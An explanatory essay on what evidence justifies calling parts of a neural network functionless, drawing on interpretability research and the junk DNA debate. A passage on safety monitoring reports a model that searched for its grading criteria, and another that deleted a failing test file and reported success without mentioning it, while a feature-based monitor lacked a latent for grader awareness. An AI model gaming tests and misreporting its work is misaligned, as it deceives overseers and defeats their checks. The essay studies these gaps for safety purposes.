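# Evidence needed to treat parts of a neural network as functionless

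## What are the parts of a network, and why would anyone call one functionless?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. No engineer decides what a particular weight is for, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each part of the network does. The field that attempts this is called mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to the researcher Chris Olah and a series of articles that began in 2020. They write that the term, in its strictest sense, covers only claims about causes inside the network.

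A part of a network, or component, is anything in it that a researcher can single out and alter, such as one weight, a whole layer, or a pattern of activity across many neurons. Calling a component functionless means predicting that altering it won't noticeably change the network's behavior. How good that prediction is depends on which inputs researchers tested and how large a change they were willing to ignore.

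### The parts of a small language model

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because many experiments use it. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). It has 12 layers, and each layer contains 12 attention heads and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

Every position in the text has its own list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each head and each MLP reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, the list is the sum of the starting encoding and the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Attention heads move information between positions, such as from "Mary" early in a sentence to the blank at its end. Neurons work within one position. Each takes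 a weighted sum of the numbers there, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and adds a multiple of the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. A head in the third layer can therefore affect the output directly or by changing what the nine layers after it read.

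After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

Two measures say how well the output is doing. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Its unit is the nat, and a model that gives the right token 49% has a loss of 0.71 nats on that token. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

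$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the intact model gives two words 50% each and an altered model gives them 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats. Loss compares a model's predictions with real text, while KL divergence compares the altered model's predictions with the intact model's, so the two measures can lead to different conclusions about whether a part matters. If an alteration improves some predictions as much as it worsens others, the average loss stays the same but the KL divergence is above zero.

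### The indirect object task

Average loss over varied text is a crude measure of what one attention head does, so researchers often measure a narrow behaviour instead. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object and the only name that has appeared just once. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names and varied the order of the two names, so that a model could not succeed by always picking the first.

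The main score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name, "Mary", minus the logit of the wrong one, "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and it favoured the right name 99.3% of the time.

A component that raises both names equally, perhaps because it helps to establish that some name should come next, adds nothing to the difference, so it looks useless by this score. Wang and colleagues also report the plain probability of the right name, which averages only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a rerun on the same model, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it counts a sentence as correct only when the right name beats every other word, not just the other name.

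Researchers find the components behind a score like this by altering them. Ablation replaces a component's value with a fixed or borrowed one, such as zero or its average over other sentences, and measures what changes. Pruning removes components permanently, usually to make a model smaller. A circuit is a subset of components claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. For the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the two usual tests of a circuit. Necessity means that removing the circuit degrades performance, and sufficiency means that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. Claiming that these 26 heads are sufficient therefore implies that the task can be done without the other 118.

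The size of a unit affects whether it looks functionless. Li and Subramani studied five models with roughly two to four billion weights. Each has 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but at least 229,376 neurons. They extracted a separate circuit for each example of a task, then measured what share of it consisted of parts that recur in at least half the examples. The median share was 88.6% when the units were heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were neurons. A neuron can thus look irrelevant to a task as a whole and still matter on a few of its examples.

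### Features, latents and virtual weights

A network's architecture defines its heads and neurons, but the network may not represent things in those units. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common view is that the meaningful unit is a feature, a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to something in the input or output, such as the text being in Chinese.

A network can hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

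When a network packs in more features than it has dimensions, the features can interfere with one another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines interference as a nonzero inner product between two feature directions. If the directions are arrows of length one in a regular pentagon, neighbours have an inner product of about 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers as 0.31 of each neighbour. A network can filter out small false readings, and rare features are seldom active at the same time. The paper leaves open how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. If it does carry over, some of the activity inside a network is a by-product of the packing, and a neuron that carries a little of many features can look like noise to someone studying only one of them.

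Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo the packing. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that learns to rebuild a network's activity at one place from a long list of units called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each latent matches one feature. A transcoder also uses sparse latents, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a transcoder with 10 million latents on an 18-layer language model, with about 88 latents active per token. When they substituted it for the model's MLPs, the most probable next token stayed the same on about half of their test prompts, which excluded the easy cases. Because latents are part of the separate model, a missing latent may reflect a gap in that model's description of the network.

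Two components several layers apart have no weight directly between them, but multiplying the first one's output weights by the second one's input weights gives a virtual weight, which is the strength of their effective connection through the residual stream. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* expands a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights into about 331 million virtual weights. Some of these are interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exist only because so many other connections have to pass through the same 256 dimensions.

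### What people do with the claim

People who conclude that a part of a network does nothing usually want to delete it, leave it out of an explanation, or stop monitoring it.

The tiny one-layer model is an example of deletion. Researchers ranked its virtual weights by their estimated effect on the output probabilities and removed the least effective first. Removing 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1 nats, which lowers that probability by nearly 10%. The aim was to make the model easier to read, not smaller, since the remaining 15% still amount to some 50 million connections, many more than the original weights.

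Wang and colleagues found that they could knock out any single MLP after the first in GPT-2 small and the model still did well on the indirect object task, but it could not do the task when they knocked out all eleven at once. Anyone who tested the MLPs one at a time and deleted them all on that evidence would break the model. This is probably the easiest of the three mistakes to catch, because running the task again exposes it. A mistake about a part that matters only on rare inputs is harder to catch, because the part's effect barely shows in an average, and the first person to notice may be a user.

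Leaving a part out of an explanation does not change the model, but it can lead to a wrong belief about the model. To explain a single output, Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph that links the active latents to the answer. The full graph is unreadable, so an algorithm removes the nodes with the least influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%, which is reasonable if the removed nodes are minor.

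The more serious omissions happen before any discarding. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, and the graph attributed the answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three "correct answer" latents, and interventions showed that they were crucial. The graph missed these because they act through attention, and the method treats attention patterns as given. The graphs also leave out inactive latents, although in another case whether the model answered depended on other latents suppressing its "can't answer" latents.

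Transcoders can themselves omit parts of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found, using a toy model whose workings were known, that the kind of transcoder Ameisen and colleagues use can rewrite a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps. The explanation still matches the model's behaviour but omits the intermediate steps.

Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, deleted neurons from image classifiers and found that those responding to only one category, such as cats, were no more important than those whose responses were hard to interpret. This is evidence against assuming that the parts nobody can interpret matter least.

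The third decision is about safety. Elhage and colleagues argue in their superposition paper that to be confident a model will never deceive, one would like to list all of its features, because only a complete list can support a claim that something is absent. In practice, monitoring uses a partial list. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic's published report on testing the model, describes training a sparse autoencoder on one middle layer and picking out latents for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, reward hacking and distress. Anthropic then sampled transcripts during training and flagged those on which a chosen latent reached the top 1% of its usual range. This caught real incidents. For example, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score. But the method did not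 monitor anything off the list, including whatever the autoencoder had no latent for.

In one episode, a model was told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. It deleted a test file that its fix had broken, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. A second tool, trained to summarise the model's internal activity in plain language, described reasoning about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned grading. Anthropic cautions that this tool can invent details, and did not test whether the apparent reasoning influenced what the model did. The sparse autoencoder had a latent for self-aware rule breaking but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. If so, a monitor that relied on it alone would have missed a model learning, in training,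 to tailor its behaviour to its grader.

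## How does having no known function differ from having no function?

Someone who says that a component, such as a neuron, has no known function is reporting the result of a search, which may have been brief or aimed at the wrong thing. The missing latent for grader awareness, for example, was probably a gap in Anthropic's tool rather than evidence about the model. Saying that a component has no function is a prediction that altering it will change nothing that matters. People use "functionless" for both claims, and for several others.

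### Six meanings of "functionless"

| Meaning | Example | What deleting the part does |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained | A neuron whose strongest activations share no pattern that anyone can name | Unknown |
| Inert on every input | A neuron whose output weights are all exactly zero | Nothing, ever |
| Without effect on the usual inputs | A head that is active on all text but alters predictions only in Finnish | Nothing that a test in English would show |
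| Effective but unhelpful | An interference weight that makes some unrelated word slightly more probable | Changes the output, perhaps for the better |
| Redundant | One of two neurons that carry the same signal | Nothing, as long as the other neuron stays |
| Dormant until a rare input | A neuron that stays at zero until somebody types a particular password | Nothing, until somebody types it |

Of the six labels, only "unexplained" implies nothing about what happens when someone deletes the part. The other five justify different decisions. Deleting an interference weight is harmless and may improve the model, but an explanation that leaves it out will get the output slightly wrong, and someone monitoring the model may care most about unwanted effects.

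*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a study of neurons that respond to a single category of image, points out that a network may copy a critical property across several neurons. Ablating any one of them then has little effect because the others still carry the property, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the property is unimportant.

### The claim in full

A claim of nonfunction becomes testable once it names four things. They are the tolerance, which is the largest change in output that will count as no effect, the inputs, the values that replace the component's own, and the state of the other components. In symbols, component $c$ has no function if

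$$D\big(f_s(x),\; f_{s,\,c\to v}(x)\big)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x\in X,\; v\in V,\; s\in S$$

Here $f_s(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$ when the other components are in state $s$, and $f_{s,\,c\to v}(x)$ is the output when component $c$ also takes the value $v$. $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, for example as a KL divergence, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. $X$, $V$ and $S$ are the inputs, replacement values and states that the claim covers. This form combines conditions that tend to appear separately in work on ablation, pruning and formal verification, and no single paper is its source.

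An invented example shows how changing any one item can make a true claim false. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and its logit for "yes" exceeds its logit for "no" by $2+\max(a,b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two neurons. On ordinary inputs $a$ is 1.05 and $b$ is 1, so the difference is 3.05 and the model answers yes with probability 95.5%. A researcher claims that neuron $a$ does nothing, meaning that setting it to zero on ordinary inputs, with $b$ intact, moves the logit difference by at most 0.1. The claim is true, because setting $a$ to zero lowers the difference only to 3.00 and the probability to 95.3%.

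- **Tolerance.** If the researcher allows a change of only 0.01, the claim is false, because the actual change is 0.05.
- **Inputs.** Some rare input raises $a$ to 5 and leaves $b$ at 1. Setting $a$ to zero now cuts the difference from 7 to 3.
- **Replacement value.** On an ordinary input, the researcher gives $a$ the value 3, borrowed from an unusual input, in place of zero. The difference rises from 3.05 to 5, so the rest of the network does respond to this neuron, even though its ordinary value makes almost no difference.
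- **Other components.** If $b$ is already at zero, setting $a$ to zero as well lowers the difference from 3.05 to 2, and the probability of "yes" falls from 95.5% to 88.1%.

The later MLPs of GPT-2 small are a real example of the last kind, because the model could do without any one of them but not without all of them at once. The choice of $D$ also matters, because KL divergence and average loss can give conflicting results for the same part.

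Most of the six meanings are special cases of the formula. A part is inert if the claim holds with a tolerance of zero for every possible input. It is redundant if the claim holds only while its copy is in place, and dormant if the claim holds for every input that anyone tried but fails for one that nobody did. Demonstrated nonfunction means that tests capable of detecting an effect have shown that any effect is below the tolerance, for stated inputs and interventions. Researchers should fix the tolerance before running the test, because they can always find one afterwards that the result satisfies.

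### What a part does and what it is there for

The formula treats a function as an effect. Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about whether that is enough, because most parts of an organism have effects that nobody would call their function. A nose holds up glasses, for example, but its function is to help its owner breathe.

One answer is the causal-role account, which philosophers usually credit to Robert Cummins. It defines a part's function as its contribution to whichever activity of the whole system researchers want to explain. Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, stress that this account describes what a part does and leaves open why it is there. It is also very permissive. *Rethinking Biological Functions* objects that it cannot distinguish a nerve cell's signalling from the heat the cell gives off, since both are causal roles, and proposes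 counting only roles that contribute to the organism's goals.

On the selected-effect account, which Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in different versions, a part's function is whatever past effect led natural selection to favour it. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, supports the account with three reasons. It separates functions from lucky accidents, so that noses are for breathing. It explains why a part exists. If zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies, then entertaining tourists is not the stripes' function. It also allows for malfunction, because a broken arm keeps the function its history gave it even when it can't currently perform that function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, criticise the account but call it the most widely accepted of those that define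 function by origin.

A trained weight's causal-role function is what the weight does now. Interpretability research mostly uses this notion of function. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the field as a search for mechanisms, in which a part's function is the role it plays in producing the network's behaviour. Ablation tests whether a part plays such a role.

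A weight's selected-effect function would be the effect that training kept it for. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) adopts this view, taking a weight configuration's function to be its role in minimising the training loss. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives an example from AlexNet, an image classifier. If a pattern of activity occurs when the input shows a panda, further training tends to keep the weights that turn this pattern into the answer "panda", because the answer is right.

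It is less clear whether training is a form of selection. On the traditional version of the theory, only things that reproduce can have selected functions, and weights do not reproduce. Garson argues that a thing need only persist better than its rivals, as some connections between brain cells do while others disappear. But he still requires a population of rivals, and gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, adjusts each weight directly instead of choosing among competing versions of it. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as the variation and training as strong, highly directed selection acting on it. That may describe the network as a whole fairly, but it is harder to apply to one weight.

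The two accounts also need different evidence. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human created by a physical fluke. Swampman's heart pumps blood, but it has no evolutionary history and therefore no selected function. The parts of a file of weights that matched a trained model by chance would also lack selected functions, yet every ablation would give the same result as on the trained model. Ablation therefore can't show what training kept a part for, and a record of the training would be needed.

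Harm from deleting a part doesn't prove that the part has a function either. Doolittle and Brunet describe a gene whose product blocks the toxic effect of a second gene. Deleting only the protective gene harms the organism, which makes the gene look essential, but deleting both does no harm. If the protective gene existed before the other became toxic, selection never favoured it for its protective effect. A network could contain a similar pair, with one component cancelling an unwanted by-product of another. Someone who ablated only the cancelling component would see damage and might conclude that it contributes something positive.

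A part's causal role, including effects that training never favoured, matters more to someone deciding whether to delete the part or stop monitoring it. Doctors have to consider the repeated DNA sequences that cause Huntington's disease, even though nobody thinks that causing it is what they are for. Training history is still useful for deciding where to look. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight that stays large has probably reduced the loss at some point. That is a reason to keep searching for its function even after an ablation shows no effect.

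### The junk DNA dispute

Biologists argued publicly over the same ambiguity. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, and little more than 1% of them code for proteins. The geneticist Susumu Ohno popularised the name "junk DNA" in 1972 for DNA that does nothing for the organism.

*An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) reported biochemical functions for 80.4% of the genome, based on 1,640 datasets and experiments on 147 types of cell. The consortium counted a segment of DNA as functional if it encodes a defined product, such as a protein, or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". A segment qualified if, in even one type of cell, it was copied into RNA, a protein bound to it, or the proteins that package DNA carried certain chemical marks there.

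Narrower definitions give much lower figures from the same data. RNA alone covered 62% of the genome. Without RNA and the broadest packaging marks, coverage was 44.2%. The most conservative count, which included only short stretches where a regulatory protein appeared to bind, was 8.5%. ENCODE considered its figures underestimates because it had sampled few specialised cell types. But it also acknowledged that some elements were probably "neutral", meaning active but with no effect on survival or reproduction.

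News coverage announced the end of junk DNA, and evolutionary biologists objected. In *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013) contrasted the 80% figure with estimates that purifying selection preserves less than 10% of the genome. These estimates come from comparing DNA sequences across species. A stretch of DNA stays similar if changes to it do harm, because individuals with those changes leave fewer descendants. Where changes have no effect, mutations accumulate at the background rate.

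Doolittle and Brunet ask separately whether DNA has a detectable effect, whether that effect currently helps the organism, and whether past selection for that benefit put the DNA there. They argue that ENCODE answered only the first question, but the public took this as an answer about why the DNA exists. They also find a logical error in inferring that DNA is a working gene because it is copied into RNA. Working genes are copied into RNA, but cells also copy some DNA by accident.

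Mattick and Dinger (2013) defend ENCODE in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*. They argue that the constraint estimates are partly circular, since they assume that DNA descended from mobile elements is functionless and use it as the baseline. They add that regulatory DNA can change its sequence more freely than a gene can without losing its function. Doolittle and Brunet concede part of this. Conservation is good evidence of function, but its absence does not prove that DNA has no function, because a spacer that must be a certain length can have any sequence. However, the highest conservation-based estimate they cite is 20%, a quarter of ENCODE's figure.

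The other main objection comes from comparing species. An onion has about 16 billion base pairs, five times as many as a human. *The Case for Junk DNA* (Palazzo and Gregory, 2014) uses this difference in the onion test, which requires anyone who proposes a function for most noncoding DNA, such as regulating genes or protecting against mutation, to explain why an onion needs so much more of it. Mattick and Dinger reply that some species have large genomes because their entire set of chromosomes duplicated, and that repetitive sequences of unknown significance added to the total. Duplication does not explain the onion's genome size, because the onion has the ordinary two sets of chromosomes. Palazzo and Gregory also note that its close relatives differ more than fourfold in genome size without such duplication.

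Palazzo and Gregory also insist that the idea of junk DNA was never an argument from ignorance, and they explain how useless DNA would arise and persist. Half to two-thirds of the human genome consists of transposable elements, sequences that can copy themselves to new places, and most of these are now broken copies. Each new copy does its carrier very little harm. Natural selection cannot reliably remove a change that lowers fitness by less than one divided by the effective population size, which for humans was historically around 10,000. An insertion that lowers fitness by less than about one part in 10,000 therefore spreads or vanishes by chance.

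Mutation rates limit how much of the human genome can depend on its exact sequence. Each person is born with 70 to 150 new mutations, and Palazzo and Gregory cite estimates that humans sustain between 2.1 and 10 harmful ones per generation. If 80% of the genome depended on its exact sequence, 56 to 120 of the new mutations would land in functional DNA. Not all of them would be harmful, but that is far more than 2.1 to 10. Palazzo and Gregory conclude that at most about 10% of the genome has a detectable function for the organism. This argument doesn't cover DNA that matters only as bulk, though the onion test does.

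The critics seem to have the better case. The 80% figure is a sound count of activity but a poor estimate of how much DNA the organism needs. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, from a later phase of the project, lists 926,535 candidate regulatory elements covering 7.9% of the human genome, though this is a narrower category, not a revision of the 80% figure.

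### What carries over to networks

Activity does not prove that part of a neural network has a function, because nearly every weight takes part in some multiplication on every input. A neuron may respond strongly to a topic even if no later part of the network uses the response. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes linking a component to a function from testing whether the component is necessary for it. The test uses dissociation, a method from neuroscience. If damaging part A impairs one ability and spares another, and damaging part B does the reverse, the two results together are better evidence that each part has a specific job than either result alone.

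A claim that something has no function is stronger when it comes with an explanation of why useless material would exist. That nobody has found what a stretch of DNA does is weak evidence that it does nothing. The case is much stronger if the DNA is a broken copy of a self-copying element and selection is too weak to remove it, because then we would expect it to be useless even before anyone searched for a function.

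The explanation for junk DNA does not apply to neural networks, because they contain nothing that copies itself from place to place. Useless parts of a network must come from something else, such as random starting values that training left alone because changing them would not have reduced the loss, or interference weights, which arise when many features are crowded into the same neurons. Mutations also occur whether or not they are useful, while training favors changes that reduce the loss, so the share of junk in a genome can't be used to estimate the share in a network.

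Networks are much easier to test than organisms. A researcher can alter any weight, rerun the model on the same input and compare the outputs exactly. Biologists rely on conservation between species largely because they can't do this to a human. But survival and reproduction give biologists one agreed standard for whether an effect matters, and networks have no equivalent. Training loss is the nearest candidate, but the people who use a model may care about things that barely affect the loss.

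### What a failed search is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a fruitless search should move anyone from "no known function" towards "no function". Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a component has no function, and let $d$ be the detection rate, the share of real functions that the search would find. Assume for now that the search never reports a function where there is none. Then

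$$P(\text{no function}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-d)}$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that a part has no function is 0.5 before any search. If a search that detects 30% of real functions finds nothing, the probability rises only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 59%, so the result is very weak evidence. If a search that detects 95% of real functions finds nothing, the probability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95%.

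The starting probability matters as well:

| Probability of nonfunction before the search | After an empty search with 30% detection | After an empty search with 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 69% |
| 50% | 59% | 95% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% |

Two researchers can agree about an experiment and still disagree about whether to delete a component, because they started with different estimates of the probability that it has no function. Someone with good independent reasons to think the component is a by-product might start at 90%, and even a poor search that finds no function would raise that to 93%. Someone who believes that training puts nearly every component to some use might start at 10%, and even an excellent search that finds no function would raise that only to 69%.

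Repeating a weak search helps only if the second search can find functions the first would miss. Two independent searches that each find 30% of functions would together find 51%. If a neuron is initially as likely to have a function as not, finding nothing in both searches raises the probability that it has none from 50% to 67%. But if both searches examine only the texts on which the neuron is most active, they will probably miss the same functions, and the second will add almost no evidence.

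False alarms, in which a search reports a function for a useless part, weaken the evidence further. If a search reports a function for 30% of useful parts and also for 30% of useless ones, an empty result leaves even odds unchanged. Tests of activity also produce false alarms, but these mainly weaken positive results. Suppose a test detects activity in 95% of useful parts and 75% of useless ones. Starting from even odds, detecting activity raises the probability of function only to 56%, while detecting none raises the probability of nonfunction to 83%. Inactivity is therefore stronger evidence of nonfunction than activity is of function, at least for the inputs that the test covered.

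All of this depends on knowing the detection rate. Researchers can estimate it by planting functions in a network and counting how many the search finds. Planted functions are probably easier to find than those that training produces, so the estimate is likely to be too high. It will be much too high for functions that only rare inputs activate, unless the search includes such inputs.

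## Have parts dismissed as noise turned out to have a function?

In four well-known cases, researchers had a reason to disregard part of a network, and a later experiment found that it had a function. The part was active too often in one case, barely changed the prediction directly in another, was only one weight among billions in a third, and made the right answer less likely in the fourth.

### Latents that are active on too many tokens

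A sparse autoencoder should describe each token with a few latents, so a dense latent, meaning one that is active on a large share of tokens, looks like a training failure. Dense latents are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and some researchers have added training penalties to remove them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens, come from the autoencoder or from the language model. They trained an autoencoder on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found the subspace its dense latents span, which is the set of directions that combinations of them can produce. They then set the model's activity in that subspace to zero and trained a second autoencoder on what remained. If dense latents were only a quirk of training, the second autoencoder should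 have developed new ones, but it developed almost none. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder had far more dense latents. The result held for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent activity that goes both ways along one line. The autoencoder's design therefore splits one signal from the model into two latents.

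The retraining test shows that the signal is present, but later layers might still ignore it. The evidence on what the signal does varies between the six kinds of dense latent that Sun and colleagues describe:

| Kind of latent | What its activity follows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation stronger than 0.4 |
| Context-binding | The topic of the current passage, whatever that is | Pushing the model along this direction changes what it writes |
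| Null-space | How evenly the model spreads its probabilities | Ablation changes the spread |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most affects share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word type predicts activation with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance |
| Principal-component | The direction in which the model's activity varies most | Close alignment with that direction, but no interpretation |

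Only the second and third findings rest on experiments that altered the model. Sun and colleagues tested pairs of context-binding latents by pushing the model's activity towards one latent or the other while it continued a text. A second language model then judged which latent's topic the continuation matched. It could not decide in 2% to 5% of cases when it was given examples of each topic from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. These latents may hold whatever the current topic is, in which case they have no single meaning across all texts for a researcher to find.

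Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features, so their results don't fully support their title.

### Neurons that barely move any logit

Some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small have large output weights but hardly change any logit relative to the others. Direct logit attribution, a standard way to estimate a neuron's effect on the prediction, multiplies the neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. By that estimate, these neurons do almost nothing. But weight decay would have shrunk their weights if they were useless, and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that they act by another route (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024).

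A neuron can affect the output through layer normalisation even when it adds only to directions that the logit matrix ignores. Just before computing the logits, the model subtracts the mean from the numbers in the residual stream and divides the results by their standard deviation. If a neuron adds a large amount in the ignored directions, the standard deviation rises. The model then divides everything else by a larger number, so the logits move closer together and the probabilities become more even.

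Suppose the only two possible words have logits of 4 and 2, which gives the first word a probability of 88%. If a neuron raises the standard deviation by 25%, the logits fall to 3.2 and 1.6 and the probability falls to 83%. The first word is still more likely, but the model is less confident. Researchers call neurons like this entropy neurons, because entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.

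The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen of them have almost no direct effect on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and recorded the change in loss over 25,600 tokens. They did this once with the normalisation divisor free to change, which gives the total effect, and once with the divisor held at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

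Lowering confidence increases the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is wrong. Stolfo and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute change in loss across tokens, so that the increases and decreases would not cancel out. They found entropy neurons in four other model families, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2.

Later work with autoencoders found the same mechanism. In a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, 40% of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues examined read largely from directions that the logit matrix maps close to zero. Ablating one pair of these latents lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, but much less so with the normalisation frozen. Some others had a negligible effect on entropy, and their role, if any, is unknown.

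### One weight among billions

A single weight is the easiest part to dismiss, usually correctly. Earlier pruning research found that 30% to 50% of a pretrained language model's weights can be removed, smallest first, without retraining. But in 2024, Yu and colleagues reported "super weights", individual weights whose removal raises a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

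Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models, setting to zero the weights that Yu and colleagues had located. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-7B it went from 9.59 to 42,024, so the model's typical probability for the right token fell from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 42,000. Its accuracy on a four-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so accuracy alone would have made the damage look moderate.

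In the smaller OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 passages that Subramanian and colleagues tried, so these weights are not dormant parts that only a rare input would reveal.

A large weight is not necessarily critical. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest-magnitude weights in five further models and saw no measurable effect. This is good evidence that those weights are dispensable on the text tested, but weaker evidence that the five models have no super weights, because Yu and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from activation spikes, not by ranking weights by size.

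### Heads that lower the right answer

Wang and colleagues found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name on the indirect object task. A researcher who judged heads only by that logit would call them defects. Wang and colleagues included them in the circuit anyway and suggested that they might limit the model's loss when it makes confident mistakes.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads on ordinary text. Earlier layers often favour a word simply because it has already appeared, as they might with "love" after "All's fair in love and". The head attends to the earlier occurrence of the favoured word and lowers that word's logit, which makes other words, such as "war", more likely. On the indirect object task, the word that earlier heads copy happens to be the right answer, so this generally useful correction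 makes the right answer less likely. When McDougall and colleagues ablated everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect remained. Ablating the heads that did the copying also weakens the suppression, because there is then less to suppress.

Entropy neurons have a related role. Stolfo and colleagues found that they reduce the model's confidence when it continues a repeated sequence, which limits the loss if the repetition stops.

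### Parts that looked meaningful and were not

These four cases are striking examples, so they don't show how often a dismissed part turns out to matter. Researchers have little reason to write a paper about an ignored neuron that did nothing. They have also made the opposite mistake and seen a function where there was none.

When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random, the usual aggregate scores often failed to distinguish the resulting latents from those of trained models. One proposed explanation is that text has a structure of its own, which random weights largely preserve. Even an untrained model gives every word its own arbitrary list of numbers, so a latent can respond reliably to one word although the network has computed nothing of interest about it. Some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but a latent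 with a neat description may reflect only the input, so a random network is the natural control. This result also weakens the case that some of the dense latents have a function. A latent that follows word type, for instance, could be picking up a property of the text that the model never uses.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, and the circuit became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata retracted that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) because no later neuron reads the combination, and he now attributes the spread to ordinary generalisation.

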